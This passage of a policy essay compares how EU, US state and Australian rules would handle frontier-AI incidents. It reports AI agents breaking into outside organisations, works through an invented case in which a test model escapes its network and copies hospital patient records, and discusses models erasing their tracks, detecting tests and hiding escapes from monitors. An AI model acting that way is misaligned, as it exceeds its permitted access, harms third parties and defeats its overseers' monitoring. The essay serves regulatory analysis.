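The European Union chose central supervision, and its AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It would normally use them in this order:

1. It requests documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
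3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a company up to that maximum for refusing access to a model or giving incomplete or misleading answers. A company therefore has much less to gain from ignoring the Commission's questions than from ignoring Ofcom's.

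The office has already used its first power. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the office had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. The questions followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations.

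By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal cases that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Two months from questions to a possible case is quick compared with the Irish inquiries, although opening a case only begins the investigation.

The Commission could have trouble fining OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. The duties on new models had applied for almost a year by July, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for what happened that month would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company had misled it in October, or if a fault in the company's risk management had continued after 2 August.

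Central supervision suits a large market. The EU needs only one team able to evaluate frontier models, and a developer can't choose the most lenient of 27 national regulators. A company also has much more to lose by leaving the EU than by leaving any one member state. However, a mistake by the AI Office affects the whole EU.

A country of Australia's size can't choose this option on its own. The closest substitute is to work with other countries, and the agreements between the Australian, British and Canadian institutes are a start. Those agreements cover testing and sharing information, so each government would still have to enforce its own law.

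### American disclosure laws and voluntary audits

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of those assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months. The attorney general can sue for a penalty if a company breaks these rules.

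New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline and creates a small office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The best argument for such laws is that they make each company state in writing what it considers a safe model, so the government doesn't have to decide a question that even experts can't agree on. Researchers, customers and journalists can compare the companies' statements, and prosecutors can act when a company breaks its commitments. Compliance is cheap, and lawmakers can pass the rules quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later.

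A company that will be punished for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vague one, because a promise to "take appropriate steps" before using a dangerous model internally is hard to break. Also, nobody has the job of checking that the company's published account is true. Earlier California bills would have required outside audits, but SB 53 does not.

The White House is trying to get audits by agreement. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may begin before they have a standard to audit against. PwC was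 in a similar position when it assessed Facebook against Facebook's own description of its controls.

Voluntary audits can still be useful because companies can start at once and auditors will learn how to do the work before a law requires it. A company that announces an audit and then hides the result might also face FTC action for deceiving the public. But a company can leave the accord whenever an audit might delay a release, which is when the audit matters most.

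Congress has stronger proposals before it. The AI policy publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the regulator block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
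- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Australian committee suggested. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

None of these is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

### A break-in during a test

An invented case shows how these systems would work. A developer in California has annual revenue of $40 billion and customers in Europe and Australia. On a Monday night, it tests the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model uses a fault in the test network to reach the internet and breaks into a company that runs private hospitals in Lyon and Sydney. It copies a week of appointment records, including patients' names. Nobody is hurt. The developer's monitoring software flags the break-in at nine on Tuesday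 morning, when the hospitals still haven't noticed it.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the developer tell? | The AI Office, if the Act covers the test | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | The government, by a deadline not yet set |
| Who can inspect the model? | The AI Office or its experts | Nobody, under SB 53 | Unclear; the new office will assess developers | The AI Safety Institute |
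| Who can stop the test? | The AI Office, but only after an evaluation | Nobody, under SB 53 | Nobody, under the RAISE Act | No power announced |
| What is the largest fine? | $1.2bn | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | Not yet set |

If the AI Act covers the test, the developer should report the incident to the AI Office by Sunday under the code of practice. It need not report if the Act's research exemption applies. California law doesn't require a report of the loss of control, because nobody was hurt. It does require one if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The developer might therefore have to report within 15 days if the agent erased its tracks, but not if it did the same damage openly.

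In France, the hospital company must itself report the loss of patients' data within 72 hours of learning about it. But it doesn't know yet, and neither the American laws nor the Australian announcement requires the developer to tell it. Patients in Lyon may therefore not find out until somebody at the hospital reads the server logs.

The AI Office could send questions on Wednesday and ask for the agent's logs. Evaluating the model would take much longer, because the office would have to find experts, agree on access and run its own tests. California's attorney general could investigate only with some reason to suspect a violation. Under the Australian plan, the institute could assess the model if the developer "operates" in Australia, and the law will have to specify whether that includes testing an unreleased model in California. If the government had placed an expert inside the company,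 as the committee wanted, that expert could have read the logs on Tuesday morning.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and reassigns them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI supervisor could copy both rules.

The developer's own engineers could stop the work within minutes by disconnecting the agent, and in this case they probably would. Stopping it would be harder if managers decided on Tuesday afternoon that the fault was fixed and restarted the test that evening. The AI Office can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has led to a serious and well-supported concern, which could take weeks. The Australian government has announced penalties that the new regulator could impose, but no power to halt a model.

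Even if Australia had that power, the computers are in California, where SB 53 gives nobody the authority to stop the test. An Australian order would work only if the developer wanted to keep selling in Australia. American lawmakers could do more about this case than Australia's new regulator, because only American courts can directly stop the test. The Commerce Department regulator proposed in Congress would fill the gap if its power to block dangerous models covered internal use as well as release. A rule requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not apply to this test.

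The Commission would consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when setting the fine, so a company that reported promptly would pay far less than $1.2 billion. In California the developer might owe nothing, because the law doesn't fine developers for the break-in itself.

Australia is considering another route. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm, if the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop it. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them, so prosecutors needn't prove that its directors knew. Information Age reported that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, rejected in advance the excuse that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The Australian offence would suit the hospital case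 better than ordinary hacking laws, which usually require somebody to have intended the intrusion. The outcome would then depend on whether sealing the test network more carefully was a reasonable step.

Suppose the agent also disrupted the hospital's booking system, and a patient in Sydney died because an operation was delayed. If that counted as a loss of control, California law would then require the developer to report it. The duty would begin only with the death, although Monday's break-in was the same as before and a warning on Tuesday might have saved the patient.

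### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

Most of the problems eSafety and Ofcom handle are unlike the hospital case. Bullying, scams and abusive images are common, and the people they hurt can complain. If a new rule cuts monthly reports of a problem from 10,000 to 8,000, the regulator can see the change within a few months and adjust the rule.

The gravest AI harms might happen once or never. Suppose a company's safety practices leave a 1% chance of a disaster each year. The chance that five years pass without one is:

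0.99^5 ≈ 95%

If better practices cut the yearly risk of a disaster to 0.1%, the chance of five years without one would be 99.5%. A supervisor that saw no disaster in its first five years would have almost no way to tell careful companies from careless ones. Politicians might also conclude that they could cut its budget because nothing had gone wrong.

Penalties after the event are less effective in these conditions. In 1984 the economist Shavell set out when society should rely on rules before an accident and when it should rely on lawsuits afterward. Rules are better when a company couldn't pay for the harm, when it might not be sued, and when the government knows enough about the risk to write a sensible rule. Lawsuits are better when the company knows much more about the risk than the government does, and they save the government the cost of supervising people who never hurt anyone.

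An AI disaster could easily cost more than its developer is worth, and investigators might never trace a released weapon design back to one model. Both are reasons to set rules before harm occurs. But developers know far more about their models than any government does, which is a good reason to introduce rules on information and inspection before detailed rules on how to build a model.

Charlton compared unaligned AI to an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. Engineers have decades of evidence about why aircraft fail, but no current test can show that a frontier model is safe, partly because the model may detect that it is being tested. A certificate based on weak tests could make everyone less careful. Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the manufacturer. The American aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on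 the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Approving the conditions of the work would be more realistic. Before a developer tested a model's hacking skills, an inspector could check that the test network had no route to the internet, that somebody watched the model throughout, and that staff could disconnect it at once. These are ordinary engineering questions with fairly clear answers, and nobody has to predict what the model would do if it got out.

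An AI supervisor could also use frequent small failures as a proxy for rare large ones. In the summer of 2026 alone, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into at least five outside organisations, including the Medicare portal's operator. Aviation has used near misses this way since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI supervisor could count escapes per thousand agent tests at each company and, if one company's rate were three times another's, ask why.

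The count might mislead, though. A company that looks harder will find more escapes, and a more capable model may hide them better, so a falling count could mean either that the safeguards had improved or that the monitors were missing more. The supervisor would need to test the monitors, perhaps by asking the company to stage a few escapes without telling the staff who read the alerts.

The comparison with platforms still holds for AI products that people use every day. A parent can see what a companion chatbot wrote to a child and complain about it, and regulators will have thousands of similar cases to learn from. eSafety's notices got companion chatbot companies to make changes within months, and a government has little reason to take that work away from eSafety.

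### What regulation costs

People harmed by a safety rule may never know it. If an AI system that could have found a tumour early reaches hospitals a year late, the patients it would have helped won't complain to the regulator. But if the regulator approves the system and it then misses a tumour, there will be an inquiry. A regulator that is held responsible only for harm done by systems it approved has good reason to delay approval and little reason to measure the harm that delay causes.

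The GDPR gives some idea of the possible scale. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of apps to leave and cut the entry of new apps by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both the use of apps and the benefit consumers got from them by about a third.

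Other studies found that large companies coped better. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for technology such as advertising and analytics tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook, which the law was partly aimed at, gained share for a time.

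Defenders of the GDPR can reply that these studies measured the law's economic harms and did not try to value the privacy it protected. Some of the apps that disappeared probably made their money by collecting data their users would rather have kept private. Google also changed its store's technical and privacy rules in these years, which makes it harder to isolate the law's effect. Most of the increase in concentration among website suppliers had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

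These replies weaken the result on apps but don't refute it. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so losing half of them must have meant losing some that people would have valued.

The effect on frontier AI should be smaller, because the rules can exempt small companies, whereas the GDPR covered a student's first app as well as Facebook. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer earning $40 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with high revenue that have trained a very large model. A training run at its threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on chips that perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. A company that can afford such a run can also pay for some safety staff.

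A new competitor would still face the full cost when it crossed the threshold, while it was trying to catch up. The law could phase in the expensive duties over a year but apply the reporting duty immediately, because a break-in by a newcomer's AI agent is as bad as one by OpenAI's.

Governments sometimes answer the objection to narrow mandates by telling a regulator to promote growth as well as safety. A regulator with both duties can end up unable to refuse anything a minister describes as growth, and the AI Office already has both. It would be better to keep the supervisor's purpose narrow and make it account publicly for the burden of its rules. Before adopting a major rule, it would estimate the expense and the delay to useful products, and after two years it would publish what both turned out to be. A company could ask a court to strike down a rule whose burden was disproportionate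 to the risk.

Australia hasn't taken the first of these steps. Its government argues that safety rules will build trust and so attract investment, but it hasn't published an estimate of what the six duties would cost. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia also attracts the computing power used for training, and sees copyright rules as the main obstacle, as So reported. Customers might use AI more if they feared it less, but where companies build data centres probably depends more on cheap power and copyright law than on trust. The duties would apply to any frontier company operating in Australia, so a developer couldn't avoid them by building data centres or training models elsewhere.

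Some duties would also burden developers more than others. Letting outside experts test a model for several weeks could delay a release and cost millions, while reporting a break-in takes an engineer a few hours. OpenAI has already said that it would support mandatory reporting, so Parliament could pass that duty alone in early 2027, with a named office to receive the reports, while officials work out the rest.
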